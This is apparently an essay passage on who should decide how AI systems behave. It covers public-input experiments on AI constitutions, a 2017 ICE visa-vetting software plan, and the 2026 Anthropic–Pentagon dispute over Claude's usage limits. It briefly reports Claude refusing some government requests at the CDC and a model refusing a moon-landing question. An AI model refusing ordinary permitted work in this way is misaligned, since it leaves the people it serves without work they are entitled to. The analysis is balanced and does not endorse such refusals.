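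Suppose a benefit claimant asks an assistant whether she has to declare money her sister lent her. The assistant could explain the rules, give a firm answer, refer her to an adviser, or refuse because a mistake might cost her the benefit. Reasonable people could defend any of these responses, but the company's document may favour one for every user. The company both commissions and develops the assistant, so no separate agency has to agree. The company's choices also affect people who never use the assistant, such as victims of scams written with its help.

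### The Collective Constitutional AI experiment

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that tries out ways for the public to shape AI, let ordinary Americans write a set of principles for a language model. CIP saw an opportunity for public input because Anthropic's training method steers a model with written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles from a public process.

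The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the survey company's tools did not let them include. They invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because trials without this filter had attracted junk submissions. About 42 percent of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, and these people had little chance of taking part, although the technology might affect their jobs as much as anyone's.

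Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on each other's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

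They chose among these using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. Suppose one group has 900 people and the other has 100. A statement supported by 95 percent of the large group and 50 percent of the small group has the support of 90.5 percent of all participants, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement supported by 86 percent of each group is less popular overall but scores 0.74.

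The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the second statement would have passed and the first would not. The rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also tends to remove statements people disagree about. One of the researchers' opening statements put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. If the process drops both for lack of agreement, the choice between them falls to the developer or the model.

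The team merged similar statements by hand and turned each one into an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's method, a model writes pairs of responses to a prompt, and an AI judges which one fits a principle better. Those judgements become training data. The team trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

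The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. Human raters found the models about equally helpful. Anthropic's model seems to have done better on harmlessness, though the difference was barely significant. When the researchers asked about claims that the moon landing was a hoax, the public's model explained the evidence for the landing, while Anthropic's model refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model more often declined to give an opinion.

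The experiment showed that changing the constitution changes the model, but Huang and colleagues could not show that the model did what participants wanted because they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. They also never asked participants which principle should win when two conflict. The public's list included principles that the model should be as helpful to the user as possible and as law-abiding as possible, so the model had to choose when the two conflicted.

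The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, according to the March 2024 model card for Claude 3. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole list of principles with a new document. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, mentions feedback from outside experts but no public vote.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

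OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than write rules. It had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for broader public input, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's first attempt to turn such views into changes to the Model Spec.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI picked prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and showed participants four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses, explained their rankings, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, and nobody had to read the Model Spec.

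OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80 percent of the time. Random rankings would have agreed half the time if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair. The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec itself matches people's preferences, since OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document.

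The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposals in two ways. A reasoning model looked for disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether these brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants wanted the assistant to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this.

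Some proposals clarified passages where participants agreed with what the Model Spec intended but found it badly worded. Others would have changed a principle. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, and says it is less likely to change the document's highest-ranking rules. It accepted some proposals for the next release, postponed others, and set some aside on principle or because they were impractical.

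OpenAI's explanations for its caution focus on political and erotic content. It says that people who ranked political answers had not necessarily considered that someone could use the model for targeted persuasion on a large scale, and that people who judged erotic content had not weighed children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the assistant. These are good reasons not to treat a ranking as a final decision, since a person can like an answer and still not want the company to give it to everybody. But OpenAI could have raised these concerns with the participants and asked again. It also did not check its final proposals with them, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

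### Who wrote Anthropic's 2026 constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail who contributed to it. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the document, and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of many sections. Several Claude models commented on drafts and supplied some first-draft text. The acknowledgements name 16 outside commenters, including the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the philosopher Will MacAskill, several researchers who study risks from AI, and two Catholic clergymen. No group of users had chosen these commenters to represent it.

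Askell and colleagues call Claude's constitution the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and it takes precedence over any guideline that conflicts with it. Its authority covers Claude and the people who train it. Anthropic can rewrite the document, so it does not bind the company as a national constitution binds a government. When the people and companies that instruct Claude disagree about safety, the results of Anthropic's official decision-making "get the final say". Askell and colleagues use "constitution" mainly to mean what constitutes Claude's character, and they compare the document to a trellis.

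Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* starts with the question of how and when Anthropic will amend the constitution. Anthropic expects to revise it, will probably consult experts again, and hopes an outside community will form to criticise such documents. None of this would give outsiders the power to change the constitution.

The document is meant to restrain even its owner, and it instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Carlsmith (2026), speaking only for himself in a lecture at Yale Law School, argued that requiring companies to publish such documents and every change to them could support this restraint, because people would notice if a long text full of limits became an order to obey the chief executive. He conceded that a company could hide the change, or that the public might see it and do nothing. The current text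 also covers only Claude's mainline models, and people outside Anthropic can't see those models' training data. His proposal would give outsiders information, but external accountability also requires a body that can block or punish the company.

### What participants could put on the agenda

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation to participants: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The invitation's wording presupposes that there will be a chatbot and that it will belong to Anthropic.

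Participants could type any statement, but the moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because rewriting a constitution would not enable the model to report anything. By the same test, they would have had to remove "Do not release this model". Even if they had kept it and every participant had voted for it, nobody could have rewritten it to begin with "Choose the response that". Pandey and Saxena's argument about public agencies applies well here, because the form had no place for an objection to the premise, so the researchers could exclude one without wishing to silence it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address public input into organisational or governance decisions, and worry that their method could distract from that work.

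| Question | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|
| How should the assistant respond? | Participants proposed principles and voted on them | Participants ranked answers to prompts that OpenAI chose |
| Which principle wins in a conflict? | Researchers left this to the model | Participants judged answers without weighing principles against each other |
| Which proposals take effect? | Researchers set the cut-off | OpenAI's internal review decided |
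| Should the company build or release the model? | Not asked | Not asked |

An earlier pilot came closer to the last question. In June 2023 CIP worked with OpenAI to find out which risks from AI most concerned the American public. The results were to "inform model evaluations and release criteria", according to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. The public's concerns could well affect which tests a model has to pass before release. But OpenAI would still write the tests and decide whether a model had passed, so the public was consulted without having any power to decide. In these exercises, neither company asked the public which customer uses its terms should forbid. Anthropic later clashed with the US government over that question when it came to military use.

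### The case for citizens' assemblies

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population. The members question experts and discuss the issue with each other, often over several weekends, before they make recommendations. Participants in Anthropic's exercise voted on each other's statements but never discussed them. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced more considered views.

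Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that assemblies chosen by lot can be more democratic than elected ones, because elections favour people with unusual ambition, confidence or connections. She has also long argued that a varied group can solve problems better than a few similar experts, since its members are less likely to share the same blind spots. This second argument seems plausible for AI assistants. Anthropic's outside commenters know far more about AI than most people, but a random draw would be more likely to include someone who uses an assistant because she can't afford a lawyer.

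Huang and colleagues thank Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, among others, for guidance. Tang argues from experience in Taiwan, where Polis was used in 2015 to look for common ground on how to regulate Uber, and the government drew on the results. In 2024 Tang's ministry convened about 450 randomly selected people online to discuss fraudulent advertising, and Taiwan passed a law on online fraud later that year. Tang thinks people agree on more than their arguments on social media suggest. The American experiment gives this view some support, because the gap between agreement and disagreement on the median statement was 75 percentage points. But people who readily agree that an AI should be respectful may still disagree about what a respectful answer to a conspiracy theorist would be.

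An assembly can also take up a more basic question than how to word a rule. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 citizens whether the province should change its voting system. They were free to recommend keeping it but proposed a new one, and the government put their proposal to a referendum, where it won almost 58 percent of the vote but needed 60. The assembly had influence because the government had promised the referendum in advance. An AI company could ask an assembly under what conditions to release a model, but the answer would bind the company only if the company or a legislature had committed to following it.

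### Objections, and the companies' replies

These exercises are easiest to criticise for their small samples. In Anthropic's experiment, the 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each. If 85 percent of the public agreed with a statement, chance could easily have put the result between 79 and 91 percent, so it probably decided some cases near the cut-off. An assembly is even smaller. If organisers drew 100 people purely at random, there would be about a 13 percent chance that none of them belonged to a minority making up 2 percent of the population.

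Huang and colleagues reply that they do not claim to represent the will of the American public. OpenAI expects automated analysis to let it listen to many more people, but concedes that an automated process may be harder for people to understand and may not confer enough legitimacy. More participants would reduce the errors due to chance but would not change who writes the prompts.

Company control of the agenda is therefore the more serious objection. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but a survey is unlikely to do that if OpenAI can decline to follow the results. OpenAI defends its control by saying that it knows about risks and technical limits that participants can't see in a single prompt. That justifies explaining those risks to participants, and perhaps letting the company delay a dangerous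 change, but it doesn't explain why the company should make the final decision on every question of values.

Carlsmith is also sceptical of small consultations, but for a different reason. He would rather have elected governments oversee these documents than a focus group or a panel of experts, because legislatures are the most tested means of expressing what a public wants. He also mentions letting users adjust an assistant or switch to a competitor, but worries that three or four leading companies offer too little choice. His preference for legislatures fits the democratic account of legitimacy well. It is also compatible with assemblies, since a parliament could convene one and vote on its advice, much as British Columbia's government put its assembly's proposal to the voters.

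Anthropic's reason for building such models at all, according to Askell and colleagues, is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. They add that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. The argument is candid and may be right about the consequences, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make it. Being a superb investor does not entitle someone to manage a spendthrift friend's money, and Anthropic would likewise need more than competence to be entitled to decide for everyone else.

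No existing electorate includes everyone these assistants affect. OpenAI's survey had an average of fewer than 40 participants in each country outside the United States. Carlsmith accepts that even vigorous American democracy would not be enough, because people all over the world have a stake. A commentary from the University of Oxford notes that many states have little capacity or interest in regulating systems like Claude, and points to growing interest in international human rights standards for AI. OpenAI's response is to let people personalise their assistants, and it may later offer several sets of defaults that reflect different values. This could work for how an assistant discusses religion or politics, since users in Kenya and Japan don't need the same defaults. But it would not help someone in either country who thinks a company in California should not train a more powerful model.

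## Two disputed US government requests: visa vetting and military use of Claude

In 2017 the US immigration agency asked technology companies for software that would predict which foreign visitors might become terrorists and which would contribute to society. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. People who work on AI opposed both requests, but for different reasons. The experts who wrote to the government about the vetting software said nobody could build it. Anthropic already had the product the Pentagon wanted, but refused to allow two uses it considered unsafe or wrong.

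### What the immigration agency wanted to predict

A week after taking office in January 2017, President Trump signed Executive Order 13769, best known for temporarily banning travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces the vetting software to the order's fourth section, which told officials to develop common screening standards. Officials had to assess whether an applicant was likely to become a "positively contributing member of society", whether they could contribute to the national interest, and whether they intended to commit crimes or acts of terrorism.

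That summer, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) told contractors it wanted a system to answer these questions automatically by searching Facebook, Twitter and the rest of the internet, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018). ICE expected the software to flag at least 10,000 people a year for investigation, according to Privacy International's *US Immigration and Customs Enforcement abandons machine learning to identify terrorists*.

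ICE had turned phrases from a legal text into target variables. The phrases make some sense as instructions to a consular officer, who can question an applicant and weigh the answers. But nobody records which visitors turned out to be positive contributors, so a model would have no data to learn from.

ICE also asked contractors to predict contributions to society after that requirement had lost its legal basis. In March 2017 Trump had replaced the order with a second one, which still told officials to look for future criminals and terrorists but no longer mentioned such contributions.

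### The experts' letter

Fifty-four experts in computer science, engineering, mathematics and related fields wrote to the acting secretary of homeland security in November 2017 to oppose the plan. The legal scholars Alvaro Bedoya and Rachel Levinson-Waldman organised that letter and a separate one from rights groups, according to The Intercept (2017).

The experts argued that no computational method could reliably assess the traits ICE wanted to measure, because nobody had defined them. Developers would have to use proxies. They might use income to measure contribution to society, although caring for a disabled parent is unpaid. Or they might treat a Facebook post that criticises American foreign policy as a sign of danger.

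Researchers could expose the flaw in the hospital risk score by comparing spending with illness. There is no independent measure of "positive contribution" to compare with income, so a vendor could sell ICE almost any score and no test would prove it wrong.

Terrorism is easier to define, but the experts pointed out that it is so rare that even a very accurate model would mostly flag innocent people. ICE's target of 10,000 people makes this worse. If 50 visitors in a year were planning attacks and the software found them all, it would still have to flag 9,950 other people to reach the target.

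The rights groups' objections applied even if the software worked. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Coalition Letter to DHS Opposing Extreme Vetting Initiative* (2017), signed by 56 organisations, called the plan discriminatory as well as ineffective, and warned that it would threaten free speech and produce leads for deportation. Software that worked well could do more damage to free speech, because visitors would have more reason to fear losing their visa over a post.

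### What ICE dropped and what it kept

By May 2018 ICE had dropped the machine-learning requirement. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an ICE spokeswoman said the agency had first gathered information from industry and other parts of government. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2018) that he was glad the department "agreed with us". Both accounts may be partly right, since contractors could have told ICE the same thing as the experts. The timing doesn't show that the letter changed anyone's mind.

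The programme itself continued under a new name, Visa Lifecycle Vetting. In August 2018 the government gave General Dynamics a $113 million contract to staff it, according to Sharma (2019). The watchdog group POGO complained in *ICE Backs Down on “Extreme Vetting” Automated Social Media Scanning* that the numerical quotas also remained.

The experts had therefore won their argument about the software, but the government could still monitor visitors' social media. People reading Facebook posts have no measure of "positive contribution" either. When nobody can measure what an agency is looking for, the agency may respond to objections about its model by giving the task to human staff, which leaves the objection to the task itself unanswered.

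### Comparable systems in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. The next month ICE hired the software company Palantir for about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials decide whom to deport and track who has left. In January 2026, 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows ICE officers possible deportation targets on a map and scores how likely each person is to live at the listed address.

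These systems have to answer easier questions than the 2017 plan required. Officers can check an address by going there. Today's language models are also much better than 2017 software at judging whether a post praises Hamas, though they can still misread a sarcastic one. The experts' argument is therefore weaker against these systems, except where officials treat a post as evidence of what its author will do.

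The rights groups' argument is just as strong if the software works accurately. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by singling out pro-Palestinian non-citizens for arrest and deportation. The ruling was about the officials' policy and would apply equally if they had found every post by hand. Critics who argued only that the software could not work would have little to say against a system that finds such posts accurately.

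### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Most of the facts in it are undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them some uses that were forbidden to commercial customers, including some offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. While these prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

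That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

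The Pentagon's phrase includes no target, unlike ICE's request, which had one that nobody could measure. If Anthropic had agreed to the phrase, the Pentagon could have decided later what problems Claude would work on, limited only by the law.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, excluding it from military contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

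Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

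### Why two courts disagreed

The government had used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation challenged there by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

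| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic pose such a risk? | No, and it has no way to reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it | Yes, because it builds restrictions into Claude that have stopped government tasks |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
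| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. It is hard to call a company an adversary while the Pentagon is still trying to sign a contract with it, but "any person" could be a well-intentioned supplier. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, also thought the law did not authorise the designation.

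The courts also used different tests for retaliation. In Washington, Anthropic had to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. In California, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway.

According to the passage in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority relied mainly on timing. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, and Amodei had published a long essay on the subject in January, but the Pentagon kept negotiating until he rejected its terms. That is good evidence that advocacy alone did not provoke the designation. But Amodei's refusal was also a public statement, so the timing cannot show whether officials were angered by the refusal itself or by its being public. Lin could point to the Pentagon's four-page justification,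 which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The evidence that Anthropic might tamper with Claude is weak. The government's lawyers backed away from the claim that the company had backdoor access. The California court describes one case in which Claude refused government requests. This happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told officials before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

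The government had a better argument about the future. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, on the "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, worried that Claude was unpredictable even if Anthropic could not switch it off. But every large language model is unpredictable to some degree, so unpredictability doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

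### What has happened since the rulings

After losing in California, the Pentagon kept its position and told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were separate actions under different laws (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). But the administration was not united. A Pentagon official restated the policy after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

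Citing a BBC story, 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October. It had planned to stop by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of so many systems, including Maven, a platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. The military has meanwhile expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown that they are hostile (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings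 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### The case for the government

Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress, which makes the laws on war and surveillance, but they cannot vote out Anthropic's executives. If legitimate power comes from democratic authorisation, as Stone and Mittelstadt suggest, the government has a much better claim than a supplier to decide how the military uses its tools. Amodei accepted the general principle, saying that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

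Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, adds a practical argument that a supplier who keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But an officer who had to phone a supplier during an attack would lose some control over the decision, even if the supplier offered the call as a concession.

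The weakness of the government's case is that "lawful" covers many uses that voters and legislators have never considered. American agencies already buy location data from brokers, though they would need a warrant to demand the same data from a phone company. Congress has not voted on whether the military may use AI to combine such records into profiles of millions of Americans. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", is a directive that the Pentagon itself issued and can rewrite. Officials also decide first what the law permits, and courts may never hear about a secret programme. A general mandate to defend the country leaves these choices open, much as a mandate to fight fraud leaves open what a city's model should predict.

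### The case for Anthropic

Suppliers can normally decide what they sell and on what terms. A printer can turn down a political leaflet, and a chemical company can refuse to sell a drug for executions. Neither has to show that most of the public agrees.

Anthropic also had a technical reason. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Similarly, a manufacturer that knows its valve fails in extreme cold should not sell it for use in the Arctic, even if the customer accepts the risk, because other people may be hurt. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, so it was able to answer him with evidence.

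This argument resembles the one in the 2017 letter, and both hold only as long as the technology is inadequate. If a future Claude made fewer targeting mistakes than soldiers do, Anthropic could no longer refuse on grounds of reliability. Its objection to mass surveillance is partly a political judgement, because surveillance that works perfectly may still threaten democracy. Its engineers' knowledge gave it no special authority to make that judgement.

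### Who gave Anthropic a veto?

Critics of Anthropic's position ask why a private company should decide which lawful things an elected government may do. Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over military operations. No legislature chose Anthropic's two red lines, and no outside body could have changed them. The support the company received in the appeals court does not amount to a public mandate, although fifteen briefs backed it, including some from former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google, and only Thayer's backed the government.

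The objection is easier to understand when one dislikes the company's aims. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Some people thought he had prevented an escalation, while others thought he had no right to influence the war. Anyone who welcomes Anthropic's limits on military AI has to consider what other executives might do with the same freedom.

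The best reply is that refusing to take part in something requires less authority than imposing it on others. Northpointe's engineers chose a definition of fairness that defendants had no way to avoid. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. Hegseth said he had many others, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. A customer with good alternatives can still pursue its policy after losing one product.

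This reply depends on the alternatives being real. The Pentagon needed more than seven months to remove Claude, and during that time it depended on Anthropic more than Hegseth's remark suggests. Carlsmith's worry that only three or four companies lead the field also applies here. If they all adopted the same red lines, an elected government might be unable to do something the law allows. Their refusals would then be power over the public, as Stone and Mittelstadt define it, and the companies would need a better justification than the freedom to choose their customers.

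A company can also reduce the problem by stating its limits before the customer depends on the product. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two prohibitions from the start, so they were no surprise. New restrictions in the middle of a war would be much harder to defend, so Swingle's point about future red lines deserves an answer. Anthropic could promise not to add restrictions during a contract, but it would then have to keep supplying the product even if it discovered a new danger.

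Congress could settle the question by banning the two uses, or by approving them with conditions. It could also decide when the government may compel a supplier to take part. The Defense Production Act already allows the president to require companies to give priority to defence orders, but no court has decided whether he can use it to rewrite an AI company's terms of use. A new law would give the limits a public mandate, which Anthropic's red lines currently lack because they are only one company's terms of sale.

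### When the state penalises a refusal

Nobody in the dispute denies that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and Lin said so. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement procedures. The Pentagon instead chose a measure that Congress designed to deal with sabotage.

Hegseth's announcement on 27 February went further than either law, because he told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they took full effect. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A preliminary injunction in March limited the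 damage.

Penalties on this scale make it harder to tell why a supplier agreed to a request. If a company would lose only one contract by refusing, its acceptance is some evidence that it considers the use safe, but if refusing could cripple the company, it may have accepted only out of fear. The public then loses a source of information, since few people outside an agency know as much about how a model fails as its developers do. A group of 38 people who work on AI told Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what could count as a supply-chain risk. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its members also have to decide what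 they can risk refusing.

The government can reply that exclusion is a precaution rather than a penalty. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, so it could have remained in the Pentagon's systems even if the Pentagon had cancelled its direct agreement. That is a good reason to control what subcontractors put into military software, as the exclusion upheld by the D.C. Circuit roughly does, but it does not justify telling a contractor to stop using Claude for its payroll.

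An early Lawfare analysis reached a similar view. It accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about supplier reliability but found serious legal problems in how Hegseth and Trump had responded. Both laws require the Pentagon to conclude that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Lin found that the government's record of its decision did not show which of these measures officials had considered. By comparison, Oakland's police must list the alternatives they considered even for a street camera.

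## How developers should respond to a disputed or illegitimate framing

Developers are more likely to face a manager who wants a model but hasn't worked out what it is for than an ultimatum from a defence secretary. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes such a request at an American public agency, whose leaders asked for a model to "find fraud where there wasn't already suspicion of fraud". One developer felt that the leaders saw it as "this cool thing we could do", although it would have produced more referrals than anyone could investigate. In what appears to be the same case, the developers tried to "get them away from this", because the model would have wrongly flagged many people and an investigation is highly intrusive.

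### Why developers share responsibility

Those developers assumed that the choice of problem was partly their business. The argument for this view has five premises:

1. A framing largely decides who bears a system's errors.
2. Developers make some of the choices in a framing, and their work puts the others into effect.
3. Developers can often foresee the errors before other people can.
4. They can usually do something at a reasonable cost, if only by asking a question.
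5. People share responsibility for a harmful choice if they knowingly contributed to it and could reasonably have acted otherwise.

It follows that developers share responsibility for the framings they work on.

The hospital risk score supports the first two premises, since changing only the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected.

The third premise is true of only some developers. Kawakami and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system called MiDAS for more than two years before it realised that the system had wrongly flagged over 90 percent of its cases. Whoever chose what MiDAS would look for was better placed to foresee this than an engineer who maintained its database. A person's share of responsibility therefore depends on what they knew or could easily have found out, and on how much influence they had.

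How much a developer stands to lose by refusing also matters. An employee who would lose a visa along with the job has a better excuse for not refusing than a partner in a consultancy, but almost anyone on a project can ask who chose the target.

The fifth premise is a moral principle. Hardly anyone excuses an accountant who knowingly enters false figures on an employer's orders, although some people would say that only the person who gives an order is responsible for it. Holding the accountant responsible does not reduce the employer's responsibility.

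Sharing responsibility for a goal does not give developers the right to choose it. Suppose the developer in the invented city dislikes the search for welfare fraud and secretly trains the model to find underpaid families. The new goal may be better, but nobody authorised it, and officials would be relying on a system without knowing what it does. Developers who share responsibility for a goal do have a reason to object openly, ask for a decision and sometimes refuse the work.

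### "The client decides", and other objections

Developers can ask a client to make a choice that nobody has yet made, which leaves the decision with the client. Many developers would say that the client should decide because nobody elected developers, and critics of Anthropic's red lines likewise complained that the company had no public mandate. This is a good objection to overriding a client, but not to asking for a decision. Similarly, a structural engineer who finds that the ground can't support a bridge tells the council, which decides what to do.

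Clients sometimes go ahead despite a developer's warning. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) surveyed people who work on AI. One had warned a client that a system for extracting information from leases might produce made-up details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". The developer then has to decide whether the likely harm is serious enough to justify refusing.

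Another common reply is that someone else will build the system anyway. Whether this is a good reason to accept the work depends on who would build it instead. Suppose a firm's model would wrongly flag 800 households, and there is a one-in-four chance that the city drops the idea if the firm refuses. If a rival would build an equally good model, refusing reduces the expected number of wrongly flagged households to 600. But if the rival is careless and its model would wrongly flag 1,200, refusing increases the expected number to 900. A developer who stays for this reason needs enough influence to make the system better than the rival's, and should check from time to time whether that is still true. The reply doesn't justify work whose aim is wrong, such as helping a council harass a religious minority, even if a competitor would have harassed them more.

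Refusing can also deprive people of real benefits. Chappidi and Singh cite research in which members of the public worried about this, and they do not treat abandoning a system as good or bad in itself. Existing practice may be worse than the model, as defenders of Amsterdam's fraud model argued. A developer therefore has to compare the system with whatever the client would otherwise do, including other uses of the same money that the client may not have considered. The case against refusing is strongest when a body entitled to decide has chosen a worthwhile goal and people dispute only the details. Improving the system is then usually better than refusing to build it.

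### What to do with a request

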